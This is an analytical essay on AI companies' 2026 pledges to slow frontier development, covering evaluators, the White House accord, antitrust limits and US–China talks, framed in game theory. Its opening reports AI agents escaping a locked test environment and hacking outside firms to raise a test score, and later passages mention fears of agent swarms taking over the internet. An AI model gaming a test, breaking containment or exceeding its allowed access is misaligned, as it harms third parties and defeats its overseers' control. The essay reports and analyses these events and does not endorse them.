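On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. That month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to slow down in the meantime.

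John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The statement makes many employees' views public, but executives decide how fast a company develops AI. OpenAI backed the effort, but a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

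In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time had come. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. An extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, by contrast, models had been too weak to teach researchers much about such risks. Amodei proposed three steps, each with its own conditions:

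- **Outside evaluators.** Each leading company gives them continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This requires the other companies to take part and, for some measures, government help.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

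Anthropic's only unconditional promise was therefore to let others check its work. It did not promise to slow down alone.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI, and Musk and Hassabis expressed support. In July, Hassabis had proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before the September alarm.

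Commentators have called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) argues that everyone may be safer slowing down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without "some assurance" that the other won't take advantage.

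Both descriptions fit an assurance game equally well, because neither shows that a company would still want to race if it were sure its rivals had slowed down.

Martin's points about money bear more directly on that question. In September, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. If investors would reward the one company that kept going, T could exceed R even for executives who sincerely fear the technology. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering, a more costly step than signing a statement. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

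### What had followed by December

On 29 September, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them, and create board committees to review the results, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

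The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Companies have started paying for checks on themselves. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential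 information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The evaluators' access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

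Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily inviting credible evaluators but considers Altman's pledge unmet. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

The pilot is an inconclusive test of OpenAI's payoffs. Apollo's part is two years of one person's work, which is very little for a company like OpenAI. The first assessments also focus mainly on whether models behave well and whether safeguards work, so Anthropic could not learn from them whether OpenAI had slowed down.

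Anthropic let METR study its pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration came before Amodei's September essay, so the figure is not evidence of whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

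METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company worried about a faster race would withhold such information, and so would one protecting its lead. In either case, rivals cannot check the removed evidence and have to rely on METR's judgment.

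By early December, Amodei was asking for laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his follow-up essay, which proposes legislation on testing and embedded evaluators, as well as a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. His call for a legal speed limit is some evidence that he doubts verification alone would keep companies in line, but he may instead want one because a voluntary agreement could be illegal.

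### The law and the interests of the leaders

US antitrust law prohibits most agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove an illegal agreement. A safety defense might fail, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

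This legal risk can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. In the first section's assurance game, joint compliance is worth 4 and crossing alone is worth 3. If a joint pause exposes each company to an expected legal cost of between 1 and 2, joint compliance is worth less than 3 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected cost is above 2, the game becomes deadlock. Companies could therefore fail to agree on a pause even if shared danger alone would have made the pause self-enforcing.

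Congress could remove the legal risk by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead sees no sign that it will do so soon. Alternatively, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would decide when work must pause. This would be easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between the companies. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI but has no power to make either pause.

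Antitrust law is strict because competitors can use a joint slowdown to protect their profits. Fudenberg and Koh cite the critics Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned in 2026 that government intervention might mainly protect incumbent firms. If a slower race keeps newcomers out, the leading companies may value joint restraint for that reason, so their support for it is weak evidence of how much danger they see.

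Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a company well ahead of its rivals can prefer a pause because it expects to win anyway. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

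The fall in AI stocks is some evidence against the critics, since investors should welcome a scheme that protects profits. But the evidence is weak because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares by then, and chip companies would lose from a slowdown even if the laboratories gained.

The critics' concern applies more to speed limits than to most red lines. A limit on progress tends to preserve the existing ranking, whereas a ban on letting AI systems copy themselves without permission binds leaders and newcomers equally. Such a ban could still favour incumbents if only large companies could afford to prove compliance.

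### Restraint without an agreement

Companies have sometimes held back on their own. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. Nine weeks later, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Both companies had also adopted safeguards against biological misuse without waiting for an agreement.

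These decisions look like moves in a harmony game, because a company whose agents have just broken into other businesses has good reason to find out why before continuing, whatever its rivals do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave up the underlying capability. Some of the changes companies made to their own safety policies also loosened restrictions. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards.

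A dispute over military AI gives better evidence about T and R. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Anthropic had rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it. In their letter, employees accused the government of dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", which they argued would work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

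The employees were describing an assurance game, and they proposed to solve it by creating common knowledge. But OpenAI and Google already knew that Anthropic had refused. If they negotiated anyway, they may have preferred to cross the red line while a rival complied, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence isn't decisive, because each could have feared that the other would accept, and the companies may never have regarded the contract's terms as a red line.

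The most recent case is more encouraging. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the companies' methods.

Publishing the methods would have brought scientific credit and perhaps some new customers. Each company also had a reason to publish before the other, because both had made discoveries. But the joint announcement gave both much of the credit without revealing the details. Publication could also have put their own systems at risk, since they don't plan to finish switching to newer encryption standards until the first half of 2027.

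R was therefore probably above T. If one company had published, the other's silence might have protected much less, so the companies may have been in an assurance game, with the joint statement assuring each that the other would stay silent. But they had little to gain by publishing alone, so the case is a poor guide to a red line that denies a company a large gain.

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Their statement announced restricted access to the findings and new safeguards, but it did not announce a pause, which would have been a greater sacrifice.

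### Talks between the United States and China

The best-known agreement between the US and China on AI may not have required either government to give up anything. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), argues that neither side's policy depended on the other's, since each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

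On this reading, the states were in a harmony game. The lack of inspections is consistent with this, because neither side needed to know what the other was doing. But inspections would also be absent if the promise were empty, since a government that secretly planned to automate its launch decisions could have agreed to the same words. The Brookings reading is more plausible, because a leader has little to gain from letting a faulty machine start a nuclear war. However, a leader who fears a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for that purpose.

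The practical talks have been harder. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to share best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", which both governments would want to do anyway. The talks on superintelligence, the incident channel and the November statement on military decisions came later. Neither government has publicly offered to give up a particular capability if the other does.

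Experts disagree about whether the United States and China should seek agreements on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and biosecurity. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals premature. They favour "parallel" action, an idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side shares its methods and takes precautions for its own reasons.

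Like the Carnegie Endowment's own proposal, parallel action suits a harmony game. It could also help in an assurance game, because a government that learns of its rival's precautions has more reason to take its own, even without a formal agreement.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet given up much to reassure the other. By July, about 150 organisations in 15 countries had joined Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to strengthen software, but none was Chinese. Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and the US government was restricting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but they prevent Chinese experts from testing American claims about the most capable models.

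Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. A Chinese offer to delay a powerful open release if American companies accepted a similar limit would therefore be better evidence of assurance-game preferences than another joint statement, especially if China let outsiders verify the delay.
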